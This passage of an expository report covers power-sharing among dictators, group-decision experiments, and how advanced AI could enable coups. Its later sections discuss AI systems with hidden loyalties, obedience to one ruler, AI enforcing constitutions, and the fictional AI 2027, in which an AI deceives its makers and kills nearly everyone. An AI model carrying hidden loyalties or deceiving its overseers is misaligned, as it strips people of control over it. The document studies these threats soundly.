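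Clarke and Stone reran 70 of the book's results using the actual scores for democracy, income and the other controls that had been treated this way. In 28, the effect of coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in another five it was significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected figure. Some of the most important results, those for economic growth and government spending, also did not hold up. A few results became stronger, including those for investment and trade.

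Bueno de Mesquita and his three co-authors replied the same year. They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion that coalition size had little effect. In new tests, they controlled for features of democracy that were not already part of W and found the predicted effect for 28 of 31 public and private goods.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what to hold constant. W and the democracy score came from the same data, so controlling for the whole score may remove part of W's effect. Controlling only for the other features of democracy may attribute to W benefits that competitive elections produce in some other way. The reply restored the evidence for a link between public goods and the institutions that make up W, but it could not show that the number of supporters explains that link.

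*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) replaces the old measure, which had only five possible values, with one that runs continuously from 0 to 1. The new measure combines experts' ratings of how independent the election authorities and opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether succession is closed to people outside a family, army or single party. It generally fitted data on 30 policy outcomes better than eight common measures of regime type did, even among non-democracies alone.

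In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) report the newest results, using the new measure on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, population, growth and natural resources. A rise in W from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, was associated with an increase of about two-fifths of a standard deviation in public goods. Private goods made up a smaller share of the total.

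The largest effect was on freedom of assembly, which rose by 1.2 standard deviations, but the cause and the outcome partly overlap, because a government that lets opposition parties operate independently will usually let people assemble too. The measure of public goods records whether all political groups have equal access to public services, so a country could score well even if it provided very little to anyone.

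The evidence is therefore fairly good that open, competitive political systems provide more public goods. It is much weaker on the effect of coalition size itself, and it hardly bears on whether five generals govern better than one. Blattman and colleagues' results on veto players fit the theory, but someone who can block a policy is not necessarily a supporter the leader must reward. V-Dem, the research project that supplied the experts' ratings, reports that researchers have begun to collect more direct data on which groups support each regime and how large they are, which could provide a better test.

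### Bargaining and coups inside the ruling group

The basic model leaves out most of what happens among rulers. It gives every supporter equal weight and the same private reward, although in practice an admiral with a fleet can demand more than a minister without troops. Colleagues in the model do not trade vetoes or back one another's projects. A challenger cannot arrest the leader and can win only by making supporters a better offer. Since the leader can always match that offer, she never loses power.

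Later versions of the theory add coups, purges and revolutions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who fears a popular revolt will enlarge the coalition, while one who fears a coup will purge it. They estimated the risk of each from the leader's health and time in office, the economy and existing institutions, and found that the coalition's size (W) tended to change in the predicted direction. The leaders themselves may have judged these risks differently.

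Illness matters in this version of the theory because a dying leader cannot promise future rewards. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army through an economic collapse, then lost it in 2017 as his health failed and his wife seemed likely to succeed him. Brezhnev's long illness did not turn his supporters against him.

Melnick and colleagues also suggest how a leader's position can strengthen over time. A new leader does not yet know which supporters to trust, and replaces those she comes to distrust. Suppose she would distrust half of her first coalition if she knew them well, and each year identifies a fifth of those she should distrust. An average supporter then has a 10 per cent chance of losing his place in the first year, but only about 2 per cent after ten years. Supporters who feel safe become more loyal, so the leader can reward them less and still face a lower risk of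 removal. This resembles a slide into personal rule, but the leader does not break any agreement.

But this model treats the coalition as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the problem, central to Svolik's account, of who will risk rebelling. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that members of a regime can hold a large share of power and still fail to check a dictator, because their conflicting interests keep them from agreeing on when or how to act. Chile's commanders failed in this way when two of them helped Pinochet remove Leigh.

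## How groups decide: experiments on risk, error and responsibility

Disagreement among a dictator's colleagues can keep them from uniting against him. It can also help them govern, because people who see a problem differently may catch one another's mistakes. Psychologists and economists have tested this by giving the same problem to people working alone and in groups, which historians cannot do with rulers.

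### Why several heads might do better

Suppose five ministers vote on whether a neighbouring country will fight back if attacked, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are right is 34.6 per cent, that exactly four are right 25.9 per cent, and that all five are right 7.8 per cent. A majority is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time. But if each minister is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than one minister deciding alone.

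Averaging improves numerical estimates in a similar way, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. If five people make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their estimates cuts the variance of the error (its average squared size) to a fifth. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to

(1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 3/5

of its original size. It would never fall below half, even with a thousand advisers.

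Rulers often make the same errors because they trained at the same academies or read the same intelligence reports. A dominant chairman can entirely remove the accuracy gained by deciding as a group. If two ministers in a group of five always vote with the chairman, he has a majority, and the group is right only as often as he is.

Frightened colleagues may see a mistake but keep quiet. Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw that each of five rulers has a 40 per cent chance of noticing. If anyone who notices it speaks up and the others listen, the group catches the flaw 92 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one ruler alone. If one of the five is a leader whom the other four fear, and they speak up only one time in ten when they notice the flaw, the figure falls to 49 per cent.

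### Students who set interest rates

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, left its interest-rate committee thinking that groups were slow and tended to compromise. Blinder and Morgan tested this with two games in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000). Twenty groups of five students played each game, and every student also played alone.

In the first game, a computer drew balls from a virtual urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point the mix changed to 70 per cent red or 70 per cent blue. Players had to name the more common colour, and lost a point for each draw they waited after the change. In the second game, players set interest rates for a simulated economy over twenty quarters. A lasting shock hit the economy, but players did not know in advance when it would come or in which direction. They then tried to keep unemployment near 5 per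 cent and inflation near 2 per cent.

| Measure | Students alone | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: named the right colour | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Interest rates: first change in the right direction | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Interest rates: average score out of 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest rates: standard deviation of scores | 10.1 | 4.7 |

The groups were more accurate than individuals, and their scores varied less than half as much. But if five independent judges were each right 84.3 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 97 per cent of the time. The groups achieved less than half of that gain, probably because their members saw the same misleading figures.

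Groups needed no more data than individuals before deciding, although they probably took more time. Whether Blinder and Morgan required a majority or unanimity also made almost no difference, because once three or four students agreed, the rest usually went along at once. If students with nothing to fear from one another gave way so easily, we can infer little from a ruling council's unanimous decisions about how many of its members had doubts.

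Other experiments have repeated the main result. In *Committees versus individuals* (2005), Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot found that committees of five at the London School of Economics also beat individuals. Majority voting explained some of the gain, and members gained more by sharing information and watching how the others voted. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan ran the interest-rate game again with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups averaged 86.6 points and individuals 81.1. Once the researchers adjusted for ability, groups of eight scored only about one point more than groups of four.

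In about half of the Berkeley groups, the student who had scored highest when working alone became the leader. Leaders broke tied votes and earned double. They had outscored their groupmates by almost 11 points on average, yet groups with leaders did no better than groups without them. But these leaders had little power. At the real Federal Reserve, the views of Arthur Burns, chairman for most of the 1970s, counted about as much as those of all his colleagues on the committee combined, according to an estimate by Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea that Blinder and Morgan cite.

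### Fewer extremes in bets and companies

Groups also seem to avoid extremes outside the laboratory. Every year thousands of people bet on the minute when the ice on Alaska's Tanana River will break up. Adams and Ferreira (2010), in *Moderation in Groups*, compared bets by individuals and by betting pools, such as families or coffee clubs, using 290,051 bets from 2002. The standard deviation was 6.84 days for individuals' guesses and 5.94 days for pools' guesses, which almost exactly matched the spread of past break-up dates. Individuals were also nearly twice as likely to choose a date earlier than any on record.

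Part of this difference could come from who joins a pool, since people with unusual hunches may prefer to bet alone. Adams and Ferreira therefore looked at 351 people who seemed to have bet both alone and in pools. Their guesses still varied less in pools, with a standard deviation of about 6.3 days instead of 6.7. But they may have saved their wilder guesses for their own tickets, so the pools may not have changed anyone's mind.

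The pools were also no more successful than individuals, as about 6 per cent of each group's bets named the right day. People can also combine their knowledge without meeting. In *The wisdom of crowds*, Hueffer, Fonseca and colleagues found that the distribution of all bets between 1955 and 2009 closely predicted the outcome.

Companies are a closer parallel to governments. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz reasoned in 1986 that a project, good or bad, is less likely to go ahead if several managers must approve it. Shared decisions should therefore lead to fewer triumphs and fewer disasters, while the effect on average results depends partly on how many proposals are good. Sah later applied the same reasoning to countries, and this would help explain why growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies.

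Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested whether performance varies more under powerful chief executives, using data on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on its board, or held several top titles. Monthly share returns at companies run by their founders strayed about 18.5 per cent further from what the overall market would predict. The difference was 4.6 per cent when the chief executive was the only manager on the board, and holding several titles had no clear effect. A chief executive's power made share returns more variable only in industries that give managers wide discretion, as one would expect if their decisions were the cause.

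The researchers adjusted for each company's age, size, debt and industry, but founders may still run riskier businesses in ways that are hard to measure. On average, founders' companies earned more on their assets, while companies whose chief executive was the only manager on the board earned less. Evidence from mergers suggests the opposite about risk, since share prices have reacted less sharply to deals by powerful chief executives.

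Chief executives may also matter less than people assume. A study by Bris and Zargari, reported in Board Agenda (2021), found that chief executives explained only about 2 per cent of the variability in stock returns. A dictator usually has far more discretion than any manager, which may be why Jones and Olken found unusual changes in economic growth after autocrats died.

### How discussion can make judgement worse

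The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how able people reach foolish decisions together. In 1972 he used the name groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the plan critically. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. President John F. Kennedy's advisers approved a landing in Cuba by about 1,400 exiles, whom Fidel Castro's forces defeated within three days. Some advisers had doubts but did not press them. In the missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings and brought in outside experts, and many of the same people weighed their options more carefully.

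Later tests support only parts of this theory. In an experiment that Matie Flowers published in 1977, some team leaders invited ideas and others announced their own preference first. Teams whose leaders invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew one another made no difference, although Janis considered close ties a main cause. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using declassified records and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained the decision better than his advisers' wish for harmony. Group members can also stay silent out of fear rather than a wish for harmony, and Stalin's deputies had good reason to fear disagreeing with him.

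Discussion can also push a group's views further in the direction they already lean. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people what odds of success they would want before advising someone to take a risk, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. After discussing the cases, groups accepted worse odds than their members had on average beforehand. Psychologists called this the risky shift, but then found that discussion made groups more cautious in other cases, such as whether a couple with doubts should marry.

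In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found a more general pattern, which psychologists call group polarisation: discussion strengthens the view that a group's members already favour. French students who admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after discussion, and their unfavourable view of Americans hardened. One explanation is that people who lean the same way mostly give one another new arguments for that side. They may also want to seem at least as committed as their colleagues.

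Polarisation is compatible with the moderate bets in Alaska, because people who disagree about when the ice will break have to compromise, whereas people who already agree can push one another further. Generals who favour war may therefore leave a meeting keener on it, and elderly officials who dislike change may leave more opposed to it. A ruling group whose members chose one another for their shared views is unlikely to moderate those views.

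Groups also spend too much time discussing what everyone already knows. Suppose four rulers must choose between two plans. All four know the same two advantages of plan B. Plan A has four equally important advantages, but each is known to a different ruler. Each ruler therefore knows two advantages of B and only one of A, and prefers B, although together they know enough to see that A is better.

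Discussion should correct this mistake but often fails to. If each of four rulers has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all four comes up 94 per cent of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up half the time. The rulers also have little reason to keep talking, since they already agree. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 with students choosing between imaginary election candidates. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full facts.

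Governments divide information in this way whenever each ruler runs his own department, as in the Soviet leadership that invaded Afghanistan. Rulers may also hide facts that would help a rival, while the students in these experiments had no reason to do so.

Working together can also make people overconfident. Bownds (2012), in *When two heads are worse than one*, quotes a summary of research by Minson and Mueller, who had people make estimates alone or in pairs and then showed them someone else's answers. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates than individuals were, and they gave the outside answers less weight. Their revised estimates would have been more accurate if they had given those answers as much weight as individuals did. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to correct a junta that plans in secret, as Argentina's did before the Falklands War, even if the junta hears their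 objections.

### Who feels responsible

A group may also do something that many of its members would refuse to do alone. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment on this with 252 people, mostly students, and real mice. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. People who decided alone could take €10 and have one mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Others were put in groups of eight people with eight mice, and all members of a group decided at the same time. Each could take €10, but if even one did, all eight mice died.

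Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every mouse in all sixteen groups died. People in groups were much more likely to take the money if they thought somebody else in the group would anyway. But the researchers asked about these beliefs after people had chosen, so some answers may have been excuses.

Most of the harm came from the rule that one person's decision was enough to kill the mice. If people in groups had been exactly as willing to kill as people on their own, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1 per cent. If all eight had needed to agree, the same people would have killed the mice only 0.46⁸, or 0.2 per cent, of the time, assuming nobody pressed the objectors to give in. Argentina's armed services worked under something like the first rule, since each could abduct and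 kill without the others' consent. Requiring unanimity protects victims better, but only if rulers do not trade their vetoes for support on other matters.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. People in groups were again more selfish than people deciding alone, and became even more selfish when they chose a second time. When group members chose one after another, almost nobody gave once they knew someone before them had kept the money.

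People outside the laboratory use the same excuse. Some German doctors who chose which prisoners would die at Auschwitz later said the killing would have continued without them. Members of a firing squad can use the excuse more easily, because one shot is enough to kill and an organiser may load one of the guns with a blank.

Groups can produce better outcomes than individuals even when each member behaves worse. Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied situations where one person can secure the right outcome at some personal sacrifice, such as by reporting a crime. One person alone is more likely to act than a group if most people are moral, because group members wait for one another, but a group does better if most people are not, because it is more likely to include someone who will act.

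Suppose that 90 per cent of people would act when alone, but only 20 per cent would act in a group of eight. The chance that someone in the group acts is then 83 per cent, lower than for a single person. If only 20 per cent would act when alone and 10 per cent in the group, the chance that someone in the group acts is 57 per cent, far higher than for a single person. Sharing power among ruthless people could help in this way, but only if one dissenter can stop the others.

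Research is mixed on whether groups are more selfish than individuals. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, reports that in many laboratory experiments groups were less cooperative than individuals and less willing to give up their own resources for the common good. But *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* finds no difference between groups and individuals in the dictator game, in which one side decides how much money to give the other. People who had first decided in groups were even more generous when they later decided alone.

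*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* reports that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but were no less sensitive to moral rules. Recent experiments found that groups interfered less in other people's choices, because members hesitated to propose interfering. Groups therefore do not seem to be generally more selfish or controlling than individuals. Falk and colleagues' result is evidence of a narrower danger, which arises when members can tell themselves that their own refusal would change nothing.

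### How far students and managers resemble rulers

The students who set interest rates all received their group's score, so every member gained when someone corrected an error. In a ruling group, a minister may gain from a colleague's failure, and the leader may treat a correction as an attack. The students also saw their results within minutes, whereas rulers may wait years to learn whether a policy worked and can blame someone else if it failed. Central bankers are more like rulers in knowledge and experience than the students were, but they risk little more than their reputations by voting against the chairman.

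The gain in accuracy should therefore be largest in regimes where colleagues can disagree without losing their careers, such as Venice at most times or the Soviet Union in the first years after Khrushchev. It should be much smaller where rulers punish dissent, as Mao did during the Great Leap Forward. Most people in these experiments did not choose their colleagues, whereas rulers promote allies who think as they do, which makes shared errors and polarisation more likely.

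The findings on responsibility may carry over to dictatorships more easily, because they do not depend on people speaking freely. An official who expects to be replaced or shot for refusing an order has a stronger excuse than a student with €10 at stake. The excuse is weaker at the top of a regime, especially in a small group that decides by vote. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the outcome half the time in a group of three but only about 7 per cent of the time in a group of 121. A member of Ethiopia's Derg who voted for the executions of November 1974 could reasonably think his vote hardly mattered, whereas each of Rome's triumvirs could have saved a friend by refusing to trade him.

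## Whether AI would end rulers' need for one another

An official who refuses an order can stop a ruler only if the ruler cannot easily find a replacement. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, govern and produce for them, so mass refusal could bring down a government. Some researchers argue that advanced AI would end this need. If they are right, one member of a ruling group might also be able to rule without the others.

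### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of the argument. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads some power through society. AI that outperformed people at these jobs could replace them, and its makers could design it to obey one person. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

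*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, points out that security forces can restrain a ruler by overthrowing the government, letting others overthrow it or refusing particular orders. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds that a competent army has little reason to save a ruler from an uprising, because it can often survive under the next regime. Machines built to obey the ruler could not choose to let the uprising succeed and serve the next regime.

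Civilians can also refuse to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions coup leaders in Ghana who handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society refused. He argues that with capable enough AI, the coup leaders could have replaced those people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make such a coup more likely. Heads of state, generals or company executives could have the AI in their institutions built to obey them personally. Someone could also build AI with loyalties hidden from its users. And a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. Traditional coups need many conspirators, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes, but one that relied on AI might need only a handful.

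Even partial automation of an army could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs, as a reader commenting on Roff's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) observed. In selectorate theory, that means a smaller winning coalition. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a loyal tenth of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. Small forces have won coups by convincing everyone else that resistance was pointless.

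### What exists in late 2026

The Forethought report, published in April 2025, stated that all three developments would require much more advanced AI than existed then. AI has improved a great deal since, but armies and governments still depend on people.

| Step in the argument | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps soldiers and officials do their work | In use |
| Weapons attack people without a human operator | In limited use in Ukraine |
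| A few people have better AI than everyone else | Partly true, but nobody is known to have a lead large enough to overpower a state |
| Machines replace most soldiers and officials | Does not exist |
| Rulers can confirm whom a colleague's AI obeys | No reliable method exists |
| AI enforces a constitution against the people who installed it | Does not exist |

According to Palladium's *War by Other Means*, both sides in Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers. Most drones there still need a link to an operator, and full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy. In July 2026, RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* still treated AI-controlled military robots mainly as a future possibility.

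Governments already buy AI from private companies, but this does not let a president run a department without officials. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites US Defense Department awards in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) describes how the data-analysis company Palantir and similar firms have spread through American health, tax and defence departments.

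Companies also restrict access to some of their most capable systems. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, to its staff, a few customers, and partners who used it to protect important infrastructure. The purpose was defensive, but one company decided who could use the model.

The argument is therefore mostly a forecast. In December 2025, Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that if AI stopped improving then, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

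### Dependence on subordinates and on colleagues

Forethought's report often discusses takeovers by one person and by a small group together, but the difference matters greatly to the group's members. A ruler depends on subordinates, who do the work, and may also depend on colleagues, who command subordinates of their own. AI could end a ruler's dependence on subordinates without ending the dependence on colleagues.

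AI's effect on a ruling group depends more on whose orders it follows than on how many people it replaces. In Chile's junta, Admiral Merino could resist Pinochet partly because the navy obeyed Merino. If machines that took orders from Merino had replaced the navy's sailors, Pinochet would still have needed Merino's agreement. If the machines had taken orders from Pinochet instead, Merino would have lost his power while keeping his title.

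Human subordinates have also helped to hold some ruling groups together and to break others up. Antony and Octavian's soldiers pressed them to make peace with each other, and Lepidus lost his place in the triumvirate when his men deserted him. Machines that worked as their commanders intended would neither desert them nor press them to make peace.

### Separate AI forces for each ruler

If each member of a junta controlled AI forces that the others could not command, each could still threaten to remove a colleague who broke their bargain, and none would have to fear his own officers changing sides. Such a junta would fit the model by Acemoglu and colleagues better than any junta with human forces has, because each member and his forces would in fact act as one.

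However, the balance between the members could shift quickly. If three rulers had powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the strongest gained 10 per cent a month relative to the others, he would outweigh the other two combined within four months. Human armies rarely grow that fast, but anyone with enough computers can copy software. Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI may compound into a much larger one.

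The members might also misjudge one another's strength, because the quality of a colleague's AI would be harder to judge than the size of another country's fleet. Forethought's report warns that leaders could also hide what their systems can do. Two rulers who both expect to win are more likely to fight. They might also fight more readily if few of their own people would die, although RAND says it remains unclear how unmanned weapons affect leaders' willingness to use force.

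A junta that replaced its soldiers with AI could be worse for everyone outside it than one that relied on people. The rulers could still check one another, but there would be no soldiers to refuse to take part in a massacre that all the rulers wanted or that, as in Argentina, each let the others carry out.

### Final control in one member's hands

If one member could override everyone else's orders to the machines, the others could no longer threaten to remove that member. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, subverts every existing political and military authority. The ruling council might keep meeting, as Stalin's Politburo sometimes did in the late 1930s, but the other members would have no forces to call on.

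One member could gain this control without openly seizing power. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a president who insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, arguing that drones have never checked whether an order is legal. Opponents would object that this makes a coup possible, but a president with enough supporters might prevail, especially during a confrontation with another country. Colleagues would face the difficulty that Svolik describes, since they could not easily tell whether each new system was a sensible purchase or part of a takeover.

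Afterwards the ruler could replace even the colleagues who had helped him. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. This is far beyond present technology, but it would mean that a ruler's death no longer freed other leaders from him, the way Stalin's death did in the Soviet Union in 1953 and Mao's did in China in 1976.

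### Why that member might still need the others

One objection is that AI may not be loyal. Veitch argues that it cannot be and that it will make authoritarian states less secure. A ruler can promote an obedient general and jail a rebellious one, but neither reward nor punishment motivates an autonomous system. A dictator who had dismissed his human commanders would have nobody to turn to if the machines failed or obeyed someone else. A careful dictator might therefore keep colleagues who command their own forces.

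The AI's unreliability protects the colleagues only if the ruler recognises it. Davidson agrees that a ruler would be unwise to arm AI that he knew to be unreliable, but told AXRP that the ruler might wrongly believe it was loyal. He could then use it to seize power, and his colleagues would lose theirs whether or not the AI later took power from him.

Colleagues may also see the danger coming and act first, as Beria's did in 1953. Forethought's report offers some hope of this. It argues that as long as nobody knows who would end up in command, even powerful people have reason to support safeguards. It adds that a coalition might defend those safeguards later, and that some would-be rulers will try to seize power only if they get an easy opportunity.

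Patell and Guest study how the fear that prompts early action can also start wars between countries. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may attack before that happens, and the rival will struggle to reassure it. Promises that seem damaging to break today may be easy for a government to break once it is far more powerful, and its intentions may change as well. But modest reassurance could be enough if the weaker state doubts that its rival could gain such an advantage or would use it to destroy other countries.

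Members of a ruling group would probably have similar doubts. These doubts might keep them from fighting over a threat that never arrives, but also from acting in time, especially against a leader who gains power gradually, as Brezhnev did. Hadshar told Qureshi that she is not counting on people to coordinate just because nearly all of them stand to lose.

Competition among suppliers might also preserve a balance. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no coup by a weapons manufacturer. Such companies have needed soldiers to use their weapons, and several would have had to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but any one AI developer would still find it hard to subvert an army that bought from several independent developers. This protection would weaken if only one to three companies had the best AI, which Davidson considers possible, or if every supplier used the same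 company's AI to design its weapons.

Buying robots from several companies would protect a junta against a disloyal supplier, but not against a president who openly commanded all the robots. To guard against that, the other members would also need robots under their own separate commands.

### AI that enforces the rulers' bargain

AI might instead strengthen collective leadership by providing the independent enforcer that Svolik says dictatorships lack. It could at least help rulers monitor one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should not rely on goodwill when someone could gain by breaking an agreement, and notes that many of the verification methods it reviews would also work within one country.

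Even if monitoring detects a breach, the rulers must still punish it themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of safeguards built into AI chips, distinguishes agreements that the chips would only help verify from agreements that they would enforce directly. Under verification alone, states comply because they expect others to retaliate if they don't. The council in Boix and Svolik's theory also depends on such a threat.

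MacAskill, summarising earlier work by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a dominant government or alliance could go further and have AI enforce a constitution:

1. The rulers train an AI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. They design all military and police systems to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building systems that do not, and consult the AI when the rules are unclear.
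3. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that nobody can end the arrangement by destroying one.
4. They reload the original version from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goal.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI followed it. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers understood an AI's internal workings well enough. Hadshar told Qureshi that it is unclear whether permanent enforcement will ever be feasible.

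If such a system worked, no member would have to risk his life in a revolt. Machines would stop anyone who tried to take over, even if his following had grown larger than everyone else's combined. This would solve the problem of shifting power that helped break up the trios in Rome and Moscow. But the members could remove a colleague only on grounds the constitution allowed. In Venice, such a system would probably have kept the ailing Foscari in office.

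Much would depend on who could alter the AI. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shulman said AI that refuses to overthrow a democracy is no use unless it also resists illegal reprogramming. A ruler who alone controlled the updates would have final control over all the forces, regardless of the constitution. The other rulers would also have to trust the system before they gave up their own forces to it. Shulman saw no dependable way to confirm the loyalties of AI from another company or country, and the side with the best AI may refuse an inspection that would reveal its technology.

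A constitution that protects rulers from one another may do nothing to protect anyone else, as in Chile under the junta. AI could make such an arrangement much harder to undo. MacAskill suggests that rulers could reach this point in stages, if a government that was secure for ten years used that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that foreign rivals helped end both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. A group that ruled the whole world would have no such rivals. Several powers could achieve much the same security by having AI enforce a permanent division of resources among them.

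## Proposals to put advanced AI under several holders

No AI can yet enforce a constitution against the people who installed it. Most proposals to keep one person from controlling advanced AI therefore divide control among people, companies or countries.

| Proposal | Who holds the AI | Who can stop its use | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access | One developer, which lets officials, auditors and others use it | The developer, and outsiders only if a law or contract gives them a veto | The developer, within the law and its contracts |
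| Competing projects | Each company holds its own | Each company for its own AI, and governments for all of them | Legislatures and regulators |
| Multinational project | A contractor builds it, and nine countries hold pieces of the key | Any four of the nine | Members with two-thirds of the votes |
| Oversight committee | One company | A majority of the committee | The committee, unless the government overrules it |

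### Sharing access or keeping rivals

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends sharing some AI capabilities more widely than others. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that were too sophisticated for the others to detect. AI that is skilled at political strategy would be available to the public or, if that were too dangerous, to auditors, board members, all political parties and foreign governments. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, but few people would use it.

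Access to a model gives a legislator less power than control would, because the developer can still retrain the model or cut off the legislator's access. The report therefore also suggests contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects.

If several developers compete, each has a system that the others cannot command. Their AIs could also monitor one another in sensitive places such as the armed forces. If a government merged the developers into one project, there might be nobody outside it with the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its AI, and the project's own auditors might rely on AI that shared the loyalty. However, according to Forethought's report, a merger could ease the race between companies, leave more time for safety work and make the AI harder to steal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and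 chip production across several democracies.

### A project owned by nine countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for joint ownership. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and agree not to train rival systems.

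The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The requirement for six founders protects the allies more than the share of votes does. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Yet the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes, even for amendments.

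The plan takes its voting system from Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some European members. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

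An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. The founding agreement required a later renegotiation, and new terms in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to move management away from COMSAT. The United States gave up its dominant position as promised. But it could not have used satellites to overpower the countries it was negotiating with, as it might be able to do with very advanced AI.

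Forethought's coup report mentions another precedent, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. But the Americans had built the bombs and kept them, and in 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it badly needed American aid and had no bomb of its own.

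### The committee in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the White House improvises an oversight committee of officials and company executives after a leak reveals that the leading company's AI may be deceiving its makers. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep racing against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and people keep control of the AI, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

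The committee can stop the company by majority vote, but its members do not hold separate parts of the system. If a president picked the officials and the company's chief executive picked the other members, two people could decide every vote. In the story, the White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest, much as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

### Nine keyholders

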